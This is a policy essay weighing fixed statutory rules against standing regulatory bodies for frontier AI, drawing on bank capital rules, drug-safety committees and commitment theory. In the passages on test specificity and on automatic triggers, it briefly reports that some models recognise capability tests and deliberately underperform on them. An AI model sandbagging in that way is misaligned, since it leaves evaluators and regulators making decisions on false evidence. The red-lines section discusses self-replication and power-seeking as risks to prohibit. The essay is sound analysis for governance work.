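# Standing deliberative bodies or fixed rules for governing frontier AI risks

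## Fixed rules, delegated rules and standing bodies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A model at the frontier this year may be well behind it the next. Several governments have started to place safety duties on these companies, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents.

People who agree about what AI companies ought to do often disagree about who should write those duties and update them when they no longer fit. A legislature can write them into law and leave the text alone until it chooses to act again, or it can have a permanent body review the evidence and revise them repeatedly.

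The disagreement became more pressing in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to attack computer systems. US officials had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI, but their statements and actions changed quickly, as Bullock (2026) describes in *Congress Should Do Something*. They acted without a settled framework. By June the Trump administration had effectively restricted the deployment of Mythos-class models and asked a rival company, OpenAI, to hold back its GPT-5.6 for a time, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

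### One duty in four forms

A company could, for example, have a duty to test a model before release for dangerous cyber ability, meaning the ability to find and exploit flaws in other people's software.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that only the legislature can change. Congress could put the whole duty into a statute, including which tests to run, what score bars a release, and what fine a company pays for skipping the tests. That would be a fixed rule, a duty whose content is written in the statute itself. Any developer could read it and know in advance whether a release was legal. But if attackers started using models a year later in a way the listed tests don't cover, a company would still meet its duty by running those tests until Congress amended the statute.

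Congress could instead require developers to test for dangerous cyber ability and let an agency choose the tests. The agency would then issue a delegated rule, which officials make under powers given to them by statute and which binds companies as a statute does. Expert agencies often make rules, judge cases and investigate violations with substantial independence, as *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out, while Congress and the courts enforce the limits. One proposal for delegated rules, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would have a regulator set safety standards and never let them fall below a level already reached. It also has a sunset clause, which would end the law after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

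Changing a delegated rule still takes work. The Administrative Procedure Act, the US law on how agencies make rules, would usually require an AI agency to publish a draft and invite comments. Courts can then strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that much of the research therefore has to come before the formal process begins. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that Congress can loosen this process by dictating how often an agency updates a rule, or by letting the agency issue the rule first and take comments afterwards. However, a US agency that adopts an outside standard, such as a technical test, must name the version, and its rule does not change when a better version comes out. Congress can adopt future versions in a statute, as it has in food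 and drug law, so even a statute need not be fixed in every detail.

A standing body is a permanent committee or agency that meets regularly, weighs evidence and revises duties. If a standing committee oversaw the cyber test, the main difference would be how often the test was reviewed. An ordinary agency may write a rule and not revisit it for a decade. The committee would review results from the newest models every quarter, say, and would have to decide whether to keep the test. This form can overlap with delegation, since a legislature may give the committee power to issue binding rules. Without that power, the committee can only make recommendations, and someone else has to act on them.

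Lawmakers can also rely on voluntary standards, which are technical specifications from organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization. A developer would then run the cyber test because it had promised to or because customers expected it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to adopt policies on what they would do if their models showed dangerous abilities. Voluntary standards can still have legal effect. In the European Union, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is legally presumed to comply with the law, so the people who draft the standard decide much of what the law means in practice.

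### The pacing problem

Most arguments for revisable duties start from the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The law professor Gary Marchant explains the term this way in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). The gap does harm because old rules stay in force after what they describe has changed, and because new problems arise that no rule covers.

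AI is an extreme case of the pacing problem, in which law lags behind technology. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes safety requirements for AI companies that tighten as AI abilities grow, on a timescale of weeks to a few quarters, whereas bank regulation works in cycles of several years. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) acknowledges that legislatures can amend and repeal laws and that courts can reinterpret them, but it expects the pacing problem to persist because legal responses often come after the fact. The same worry shapes current bills. When members of the US House from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 (MLex, *US House lawmakers introduce law to establish oversight of advanced AI*, 2026), the think tank FAI praised the bill for keeping today's technical standards out of the statute.

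*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that the law should not try to keep up with technology, since general principles on harm, fraud and contract already cover most of what new machines do. Dickinson also objects to relying on agencies, because rulemaking now involves so many procedures that agencies avoid it, a condition lawyers call ossification, and the rules become outdated anyway. If he is right about agencies, the pacing problem weakens the case for slow statutes but does not favour any particular replacement, and a standing body would still have to show that it can act quickly.

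### What makes a body deliberative

A committee is deliberative only if it does more than approve what its staff put in front of it. The usual account of deliberation comes from political theory. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson were writing about whole democracies, but their criteria fit a committee quite well. Those who decide must give reasons, and the people affected must be able to understand those reasons. The process must end in a decision that binds for some period, unlike a seminar. The decision must also stay open to challenge, because the people who made it may have been wrong. In a companion essay on bioethics, *The purpose of deliberative democracy, conclusion*, they apply this last point directly to committees, arguing that the work of any committee, commission or board should count as provisional.

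For a body that sets AI safety duties, this means publicly named members, disclosed evidence, written reasons, and a way to reopen the decision. Most citizens cannot judge the cyber test for themselves. Gutmann and Thompson allow people to rely on experts who explain the basis of their conclusions in plain terms, provided there is some independent ground for trust, such as a good past record or scrutiny by other experts. The test also raises a problem of secrecy, since publishing every detail of how it measures hacking ability could help hackers. Gutmann and Thompson accept secret evidence if there are good reasons for the secrecy and a chance to challenge the evidence later. An AI committee would probably rely on that exception often, and the more it did so, the less outsiders could check.

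### How specific a duty is, and who may change it

Debates about fixed rules tend to run two questions together. One concerns the text of the duty, which may be detailed or general. The other concerns the power to alter that text. The cyber test shows that the answers can vary separately:

| | Only the legislature can change it | A standing body can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific duty | The statute lists the cyber tests and the score that bars release | The committee publishes the tests and the score, and replaces them as models improve |
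| General duty | The statute requires "adequate" testing for cyber ability | The committee requires adequate testing and revises its guidance on what is adequate |

The complaint that fixed rules go out of date applies mostly to the top left cell. A general duty in a statute goes out of date slowly, and a standing body can write detailed rules that are as rigid as a statute if it never revises them.

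*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early treatment of both questions for AI. It places duties on a spectrum from principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", to rules, such as a limit of 70 miles per hour. A duty can be set out in legislation, regulation (the paper's word for rules that agencies issue) and voluntary standards, with each level adding detail to the one above. That layering probably explains why people confuse the two questions, since in practice the detailed text is usually at the level that is easiest to change.

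Schuett and colleagues decide how specific a duty should be by asking how well anyone understands the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far companies already have an incentive to behave that way. They decide who should specify the duty by asking which actors have the expertise and information, how often the text will need updating and how hard that is, whose incentives fit the public goal, and whether those higher up can oversee those below. A standing committee has no level of its own in this scheme, but could sit at the level of regulation or of standards, depending on its powers. The scheme also sets aside how binding a requirement is, which matters a great deal for standing bodies.

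In 2024 they recommended keeping the duty to test general at all three levels. Evaluation was, in their view, more art than science, and much of the skill lay in elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and further training to draw out what a model can do. Companies knew how to do this with their own models and governments did not. For duties to report information to government, they instead recommended fairly specific text, because it was clear what to ask for and companies had reasons to hold back. They expected the whole approach to become more rule-based with time. Regulation can also become less rule-based. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and turned towards principles from the 1990s, after the detail had proved burdensome without preventing serious accidents.

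Part of this is out of date, because the EU has turned testing duties into a working code of practice, finalised in July 2025, and the tools have improved. But Mehta observes that reliable elicitation has become harder at the frontier, because some models recognise a test or deliberately underperform on it. A statute that required the test methods of 2024 would not have addressed this problem.

### A duty to argue that a system is safe

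A safety case avoids the need to list tests. It is a document in which a developer argues, step by step and with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with specific rules, under which a developer shows, for example, that it ran the required cyber tests. In a safety case, the developer has to show that the model will not cause unacceptable harm. It chooses its own evidence and has to persuade a reviewer who starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

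Safety cases took hold in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics said that design rules gave companies no reason to think about safety as a whole. In a sketch of how a safety case might work for AI, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer argues that the model could not do such damage even if it tried. The argument leaves a margin for later improvements, and once improvements exceed that margin, the developer must prepare a new case, without anyone having to amend the rule.

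Rules are public, short and fairly easy for outsiders to check, while a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement. Buhl and colleagues could not decide which approach is more open to industry influence. Companies can lobby over the drafting of a rule, but a subjective review leaves more room for favours. They offered their sketch as an illustration, and found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly believe they do. For the choice between statutes and standing bodies, the important effect is that safety cases give power to reviewers. Even if a legislature wrote the duty to argue for safety into a statute and never amended it, whoever reviews the arguments would make the real decisions.

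### Why bank rules and drug safety

No standing body for frontier AI has a record long enough to judge, but two bodies in other fields do. The Basel Committee, a permanent committee of bank supervisors, has set international bank standards since the 1970s. The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) is the European Medicines Agency's standing committee on drug safety.

The Basel Committee mostly writes rules in advance, such as how much capital a bank must hold before losses arrive, while PRAC mostly reacts to reports of harm from medicines already in use. PRAC's work often begins with a signal, which is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a previously unknown harm, or that a known harm may have changed. Frontier AI needs both kinds of work, such as cyber tests before release, which resemble bank rules, and incident reports after release, which resemble drug safety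 reports.

Writers on AI already borrow from both fields. Mehta applies six mechanisms from Basel III, the bank standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, to AI companies, and argues that any AI reporting scheme should stay open to revision, citing the Basel Committee's successive versions of its standards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses adverse event reporting, which is familiar from medicine. The drug comparison has a weakness, however. A committee that reacts to reports depends on receiving them, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that AI lacks the institutions to support consistent reporting.

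Both bodies also publish records of their work. EMA posts the agendas, minutes and highlights of PRAC's monthly meetings on its *Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)* page. The Basel Committee consults publicly on its draft standards and normally publishes the replies. Both also depend on the industry they oversee. Banks are allowed to calculate parts of their risk with their own models, and PRAC reads safety reports and study results that drug companies supply. AI regulators are in the same position, or perhaps a worse one, because developers learn about a new model first and some of what they know is hard to write down.

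The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) and the European Medicines Agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) are less useful as models for a body that issues binding orders. Under the BCBS *Charter*, the Committee's decisions have no legal force, and the agency's *Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee Rules of Procedure* (2021) give PRAC the task of making recommendations and giving advice.

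### Four points in dispute

Speed is the point people raise most often. It is measured by responsiveness, or how soon a duty changes after evidence of a new risk appears. Consultation and consensus take time, and many organisations that meet often still decide slowly, so a body that meets every month may not respond much faster than a legislature.

Regulatory learning means correcting a rule because someone measured its results and found them inadequate. A committee can revise a rule often without finding out whether the last version worked, so defenders of standing bodies need to show that these bodies learn in this way before a disaster forces them to.

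Regulators can also be captured, meaning that they serve the firms they regulate instead of the public. Each time a regulator revises its rules, companies get another chance to lobby it, and they bring information it cannot get elsewhere. Companies lobby legislatures too, so the dispute is over whether regulators or legislatures resist lobbying better.

Finally, these arrangements differ in binding power. A statute binds companies even when its content is out of date. A committee without authority, however good its evidence, depends on others to carry out its decisions, and they may take years or refuse.

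## The case for fixing duties in legislation

Elected legislators write statutes, debate them in public and can lose their seats over them. How much danger an AI company may impose on everyone else is partly a question of what people are willing to accept, which expertise in testing models can't answer. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany raises a similar objection to AI companies' voluntary promises about dangerous abilities. The promises carry no penalties, don't cover every company, and let each company decide privately what is sufficient. A committee of appointed experts would be more open than a company, but its members would also decide how much risk the public bears without facing voters.

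Fixed duties let companies plan. Training a frontier model takes months and a lot of money, so a developer wants to know at the start which duties will apply at the end. Skladany writes that many AI engineers admit to giving safeguards too little thought because they fear falling behind less careful rivals. A duty that every company can anticipate reduces that fear. Judges also have an easier job because they only have to decide whether a company did what the text required.

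Simple duties are also easier to enforce. Kwak (2012), summarising the debate over bank rules, reports that supporters of simple rules think they are easier to monitor and harder to game. An inspector can check whether a company published a report by 1 March, but judging whether its testing was "adequate" takes specialists, whom the government may not have.

### Rules that weaken without an amendment

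Supporters of fixed rules also worry that officials will let a duty weaken gradually without the public noticing. Their best example is bank capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The 1988 Basel standards set required capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's assets after each is multiplied by a percentage based on its riskiness. From 1996, regulators let banks calculate some of these percentages with their own statistical models, called internal models, if their supervisors gave permission.

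Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, tracked 17 large international banks in *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* (2013). Their average risk weight fell from over 70% in 1993 to below 40% at the end of 2011. For a bank with $100 billion of assets, that would cut required capital from $5.6 billion to $3.2 billion, with the 8% minimum capital ratio unchanged.

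Haldane thought it more likely that banks had gamed the risk weights than that they had bought safer assets or become better at managing risk, because their borrowing relative to capital rose to record levels before the 2008 crisis. He cited a 2012 McKinsey survey in which 65% of firms were "optimising" the weights in some way. When UK regulators asked banks to assess identical hypothetical portfolios, the highest risk weights were three to five times the lowest.

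Congress had already responded with the Collins Amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which prevents a bank using its own model from holding less capital than the simple standard method would require. An AI law could similarly name a minimum set of safety duties that no agency may waive. But the Basel decline happened while the headline number stayed the same. If a statute fixed a pass mark for the cyber test but let developers design the test, the duty could weaken in the same way.

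### Why officials who can revise a rule may give way

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that leaving officials free to choose policy can lead to worse results than binding them in advance, even when they are well informed and want exactly what the public wants. The economist Stanley Fischer dates the stronger case for rules to that year. Until then, discretion had seemed at least as good as any rule, because officials who were free to choose could always adopt a good policy without being bound to it.

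One of their examples is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build houses. If the government would never build levees there, sensible people would live elsewhere. But people know that once houses exist, the government will protect them, because protection is then the best choice. So they build, and the army engineers follow with dams and levees. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

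The mathematics is short. Suppose there are two periods, with government policies π₁ and π₂ and private decisions x₁ and x₂, and let S measure how well society does. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be. An official who chooses π₂ in the second period can no longer affect x₁, and picks the policy at which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

Someone who could commit to π₂ beforehand would also count its effect on x₁, and would choose the policy at which

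(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term, which represents the houses, is zero only if expectations about π₂ don't affect what people do first, or if what they do first doesn't matter to society. Otherwise, an official who chooses the best action at each moment gets a worse result than one who committed in advance. Kydland and Prescott apply the same reasoning to inflation. In their model, a central bank that is free to choose each year produces higher inflation than one that must keep prices stable, and unemployment is no lower.

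An AI committee could be in the same position. Suppose a developer spends a billion dollars training a model, which then fails the cyber test. A safer model would have been better, but the money is spent and customers are waiting. Even a committee that is neither corrupt nor short-sighted might reasonably decide that a looser test with some extra monitoring is now the best available option. A developer that expects this has less reason to build a model that passes the original test.

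A legislature can also back down, but getting an amendment through two chambers of Congress is harder than getting one through a single committee meeting. The slowness that lets statutes go out of date therefore also makes their threats more believable. Kydland and Prescott were defending well-chosen rules, and a rule in their sense can respond to events as long as the response is settled in advance. So their argument is compatible with a statute that changes on a schedule, or with a committee whose power to relax a duty is tightly limited.

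### Simple rules when nobody knows the odds

Kydland and Prescott assumed that officials understand the world well, but another argument for fixed rules assumes that they don't. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, point out that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. They think bank regulators should also rely more on simple rules.

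Their reasoning depends on the difference between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. A rule that takes more into account does better when the odds are known, but when they are unknown, the rule-maker has to estimate everything from past data, and a detailed rule can end up fitting accidents that won't recur. The error in a prediction comes partly from bias (how far the method is off on average) and partly from variance (how much its answer changes from one sample to the next). Complicated methods tend to have low bias but, when data are scarce, very high variance. In one of Haldane and Madouros's simulations of share prices, a simple model predicted better than a model of the correct form until there were about 400 years of data.

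The Basel rules grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 347 in 2004 and 616 in 2010. A large bank once needed fewer than ten calculations to work out its required capital, and by 2012 it needed several million.

To see whether the detail helped, Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006, 37 of which later failed or needed government rescue. They compared the Basel ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets with the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total unweighted assets. The failed banks' Basel ratios did not differ significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were significantly lower, by 1.2 percentage points on average. Among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, however, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio.

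Later work has supported the main finding but made it less useful as an argument for statutes. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) studied 116 large banks, 42 of which failed. A leverage ratio below 4.15% identified 74% of the failures but also wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors. This was better than the risk-weighted ratio, but still not very reliable. Aikman and colleagues also note that the banks' 2006 figures used the 1988 method, which had only a few categories of risk. The comparison therefore couldn't test the much more elaborate 2004 rules. They could test those only in simulations, where the model-based method did worse on most company loans but better on the very riskiest. Adding a simple floor improved it.

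Bank of England researchers Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) then tested whether several measures identify failing banks better than one. They studied 76 large banks using the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of funding stability. When the target was to catch fewer than 80% of failures, the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three together. For higher targets the combination did better, which matters because missing a large failing bank is very expensive.

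Buckmann and colleagues also found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor everywhere except North America, where regulators already enforced one before the crisis. This fits Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, although they allow that regional differences could explain the exception. If Goodhart's law is the explanation, it's a serious problem for fixed rules, because a simple number might work well only until a legislature writes it into law and companies start working to hit it.

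The banking evidence is a good reason to prefer a few simple duties that back each other up, but it leaves open which institution should set them. Haldane and Madouros wanted a shorter rulebook and fewer, more experienced supervisors who used more judgement. Regulators can adopt simple rules. The Basel Committee adopted an international leverage ratio in 2010, and in December 2025 the European Central Bank recommended cutting the leverage framework from four elements to two (*Governing Council proposes simplification of EU banking rules*, 2025). Legislatures can also write long and complicated laws. Congress answered the Great Depression with the 37-page Glass-Steagall Act and the 2008 crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act, which has 848 pages and requires almost 400 further rules from agencies.

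### Red lines

Haldane and Madouros thought that outright prohibitions hold up best under uncertainty. They wrote that "Thou shalt not" is less likely to fail than "Thou shalt provided the internal model is correct". In AI, such prohibitions are usually called red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety organised, has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel and Turing prizes. The signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what people must never do with them. The organisers don't endorse a particular list, but their examples include bans on giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons and on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack critical infrastructure.

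A prohibition like the nuclear one suits a statute much better than a test protocol does. People will still want to avoid the prohibited result in twenty years, whatever kind of model is involved, while test methods become outdated as models change. Prohibitions also benefit most from being fixed in advance, because somebody will eventually have a strong reason to ask for an exception.

Fixed duties still need clear definitions. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, compares a ban on self-replication with a ban on power-seeking. Copying itself without human approval is an identifiable act by a system. Power-seeking is much vaguer, since a system may look for more computing power just to finish the job its user gave it. The essay suggests defining power-seeking as any action that substantially increases the system's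 ability to achieve goals later. Read literally, that definition might cover an assistant that installs a useful program.

Proving compliance is the harder problem. Limits on how people use AI resemble ordinary criminal law, and a government can enforce them against whoever breaks them. Limits on what a system may do require the developer to show, before release, that it will stay within them. According to the same essay, developers of current language models probably can't show this, because nobody can fully trace why a model acts as it does and users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. The essay argues that developers should then build their systems differently. A legislature that took this literally would ban much of the present industry. If it accepted less than proof, whoever reviewed the evidence would in effect decide which systems could be released, as with a safety case.

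### Statutes with changes built in

A legislature that distrusts standing bodies can still allow for change by specifying in the statute when it should happen. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) would prefer legislatures to mostly leave AI alone, but they recommend several such provisions for the laws that do pass.

Supporters of a law with a sunset clause have to win another vote to keep it, which in theory means showing that it worked, but legislatures don't always reconsider so carefully. Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years in 1994 and let the ban lapse in 2004. It gave sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It extended the other two several times until they lapsed in 2020, when it failed to agree on a renewal. Two laws are too few to show how legislatures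 usually behave, but in both cases the deadline forced a decision without guaranteeing that evidence would settle it. Sunset clauses also weaken commitment, because a company that expects a duty to expire soon can put off an expensive change and lobby against renewal.

A delayed-start clause, which Dickinson and Frazier call a sunrise clause, keeps a law from taking effect until some condition is met, such as an agency having staff who can evaluate the safety documents the law requires. Without such staff, they argue, companies produce paperwork and the public gets only the appearance of oversight. But opponents could keep the law from ever taking effect by refusing to fund the agency.

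A mandatory review requires someone to assess what the law achieved. Dickinson and Frazier want the statute to name the reviewers and their measures, and to state which findings lead to revision or repeal. They warn that a badly designed review becomes a ritual, and they have similar complaints about US environmental impact statements. An average statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, yet the Government Accountability Office found little information on whether the process is worth it. Good reviews of AI duties would need permanent staff with access to companies' data, and a legislature that provided both would have created most of a standing body, except for the power to change the rule.

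Skladany's preferred device is the automatic trigger, a duty that takes effect when a measurement crosses a set level. Triggers can form a sliding scale, with duties that grow as models become more capable. A statute on cyber ability could contain a scale like this invented one, using the share of tasks a model completes on a named hacking test:

| Score on the test | What the developer must do |
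|---|---|
| Below 30% | Report the score to the government |
| 30% to 60% | Also give outside testers access for 30 days before release |
| Above 60% | Also release the model only to organisations the government has vetted |

Suppose a developer's spring model scores 22%. The developer reports the score and releases the model. Its autumn model scores 47%, so outside testers get their 30 days, and no official has to decide anything. The next model scores 63% and can go only to vetted organisations. By then the company may have spent heavily on it and have customers waiting, but nobody has the power under the statute to relax the duty. The rule adapts to events and still provides the kind of commitment Kydland and Prescott had in mind. The developer also knew about all three duties before it started training.

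A statute that uses a test to trigger duties has to name the test, but within a year or two the best models may get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Developers could also train a model to do badly on those tasks, or a model might recognise the test and deliberately underperform, as some already do. Legislators have had a similar problem with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because thresholds meant for a few of the largest models soon cover many more. If only the legislature can replace an outdated measure, the trigger will go out of date along with the rest of the statute. A trigger also can't respond to a danger that legislators never thought of measuring.

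### Leaving it to the courts

Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will use these devices, because funding evaluators and admitting mistakes win few votes, while passing a law looks decisive. They expect hasty statutes that are then hard to change, because companies reorganise around them and people whose work depends on the rules defend them. Their example is a California rule on the flammability of furniture, which in effect became a national standard before people understood the harm to health from the flame retardants that manufacturers used to meet it. Kydland and Prescott would count this persistence as commitment, but Dickinson and Frazier see it as the main danger. Both can be right, because the value of a rule that is hard to change depends on whether it was well chosen.

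Dickinson and Frazier would rely mainly on the common law, the principles that judges develop case by case. If a chatbot's maker keeps publishing a false and damaging statement about someone after learning that it is false, a court can apply the ordinary law of defamation. If an autonomous machine injures someone, the court asks whether the design was defective or the operator careless. Legislatures don't have to predict the technology, and judges don't have to decide now how the law should treat a product that may exist in five years. Lawsuits also bring out facts about what went wrong. Dickinson and Frazier admit that courts can be slow and inconsistent, but they think slowness is better than writing an early mistake into law.

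This argument is strong for harms that happen often, one at a time, to people who know who hurt them, but much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. Insurance would help only up to the limit of the policy. The essay on the OECD's site argues more simply that no later penalty can deter an irreversible loss of control over an AI system. Catastrophes are also rare, so courts would have few cases to learn from, and the first could come only after the worst harm was done.

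Some harms are spread too thinly for any one victim to sue. If an AI-assisted fraud takes $20 from each of five million people, the total is $100 million, but no single victim has a reason to hire a lawyer. Class actions, in which many victims sue together, partly solve this problem when the victims can find each other and have similar claims.

Other harms are hard to trace. A hospital whose records disappear in a cyberattack may never learn who the attacker was, let alone which company's model the attacker used. Dickinson and Frazier mention legal doctrines that help when proof is difficult. One makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, and another lets a court infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened. Under either doctrine, the hospital would still have to identify a defendant. A statute could give it some chance of doing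 so by requiring developers to keep records of how people use their most capable models and to report serious incidents. Dickinson and Frazier leave room for something like this, since they accept narrow, temporary statutes where a truly new risk leaves a gap in the common law.

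## The case for a standing body, and who would run it

Supporters of standing bodies want an institution that can repeatedly spell out what a general law means in detail, both before anyone acts, as legislatures try to do, and afterward, as courts do. Their theory predates the AI debate and comes mostly from the economics of law and the study of financial and environmental regulation.

### When detail is worth its cost

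*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the cost of deciding what a law requires before people act with the cost of deciding it afterwards. Kaplow calls the law a rule in the first case and a standard in the second. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a judge decides after an accident what was reasonable.

Rules take more work to write than standards, because officials have to study the problem first. But standards take more work each time somebody uses them, since every company needs advice on what they mean and every court has to decide afresh. Rules are therefore worth writing for things that many people do often. They also tend to guide behaviour better, because people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

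Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cyber test costs $5 million to develop and makes each release $400,000 cheaper to judge. The test pays for itself at the thirteenth release. If developers release 20 frontier models a year and the test stays useful for two years, it saves $16 million over 40 releases. If advances in models make it obsolete in six months, it covers only ten releases and saves $4 million, less than the $5 million it cost.

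So detailed rules are a poor investment in a fast-changing field with few companies, unless revising them is cheap. A permanent staff that already has the computers, the data and the previous version might update the test for $1 million, and the savings from three releases would cover that. But the body would also have to pay its staff in quiet years. Cheaper assessments alone could never justify a budget of $50 million a year, so the body's supporters have to show that it would prevent harm.

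### Harms that nobody listed

Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Incomplete Law*, explain when a regulator is likely to prevent harm better than a court. They call a law complete if it covers every relevant case so clearly that nobody has to interpret it, and they think no real law is complete. Some laws have gaps and others have vague wording. Adding detail doesn't make a law complete, because even a very specific law will leave out something that matters in a later case. Laws on fast-changing technology are especially incomplete.

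Somebody therefore needs the power to interpret the law, adapt it and extend it to new cases, which Pistor and Xu call residual lawmaking power. A legislature uses this power before harm happens. A court uses it afterwards, and only if someone brings a case, because a court that started its own cases would no longer look neutral. A regulator can write rules beforehand, and can also investigate and stop an activity without waiting for a victim to sue.

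Regulators don't always do better than courts. In a companion paper, *Law enforcement under incomplete law* (2002), Pistor and Xu point out that acting early is expensive and may stop beneficial activities. They prefer regulators only if the law is highly incomplete, the potential harm to other people is large, and officials can identify in advance the type of action that causes it. Financial markets met these conditions. In England, the United States and Germany, regulators with both powers appeared after courts had failed to enforce very incomplete laws effectively.

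Frontier AI clearly meets the first two conditions but only partly meets the third. Training or releasing a very large model is easy to recognise, and so few companies do it that a regulator would know where to look. It is much harder to describe in advance what makes a particular model dangerous. The theory therefore better supports a body that examines each major model than one that writes detailed instructions for building them.

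Pistor and Xu assume that legislatures, courts and regulators all want what is best for society. They set regulatory capture aside as a secondary problem, because abolishing a captured regulator would bring back the weak enforcement that led to its creation. This is fair, but a captured regulator could be worse than none if its approval persuades everyone else to stop checking.

They also warn about deciding cases one at a time. In the nineteenth century, American legislatures often passed a separate bill to create each company. These bills could be tailored to each company, but they invited lobbying and led to allegations of corruption. Delaware passed a general incorporation law in 1883, but companies kept seeking special treatment, so the state banned the separate bills in its 1897 constitution.

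When the US government intervened over Mythos and GPT-5.6 in 2026, officials dealt with one company's model at a time. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the government had shown it could stop a model from spreading, but had not settled who should decide or what evidence should count. A standing body would at least put every company through the same procedure.

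### Making revision a duty

A regulator that can revise its rules may never do so. Two groups of scholars have tried to make revision part of its job.

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed the idea of experimentalist governance largely from the European Union. A central body and the organisations below it agree on broad goals and on how to measure progress. Each organisation chooses its own methods, reports its results and has its peers review them. The participants then revise the goals, measures and procedures based on what they learn.

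Suppose every AI developer had to keep criminals from using its models to break into hospital computer systems. One developer might sell its strongest model only to customers it had vetted, while another sold to anyone and monitored use. After six months a committee would compare how many attacks got through under each method, and might make the better one compulsory. The comparison works only if developers report their failures honestly, and competition gives them good reason not to. Sabel and Zeitlin's answer is a penalty default, a consequence so unattractive that everyone would rather cooperate. For AI, it could be a ban on releasing models from any developer that withholds its results.

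Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen call their version planned adaptation. Officials commit in advance to re-examine a rule and arrange for someone to gather new evidence before the review. The US Clean Air Act works in much the same way. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review national air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency has often missed the deadline, so even a duty to review needs someone to enforce it. When McCray, Oye and Petersen surveyed American health, safety and environmental programmes in 2010, they found few real examples of planned adaptation.

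Unlike a sunset clause, a scheduled review leaves the old rule in force until officials replace it.

### Who decides what counts as a frontier model

Writers on AI had adopted much of this theory by 2023, when Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They wanted a process for setting and updating safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through a supervisory authority or licences. They considered industry self-regulation a useful start, but not enough. American states have since passed laws on reporting and transparency, but the supervisory authority is still debated.

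In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) defend a more cautious version. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost any amount of public money on preparing the government to regulate well later. They doubt that officials can predict a technology's path. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. But recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will start too late. In the meantime, it can collect information without burdening companies much. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

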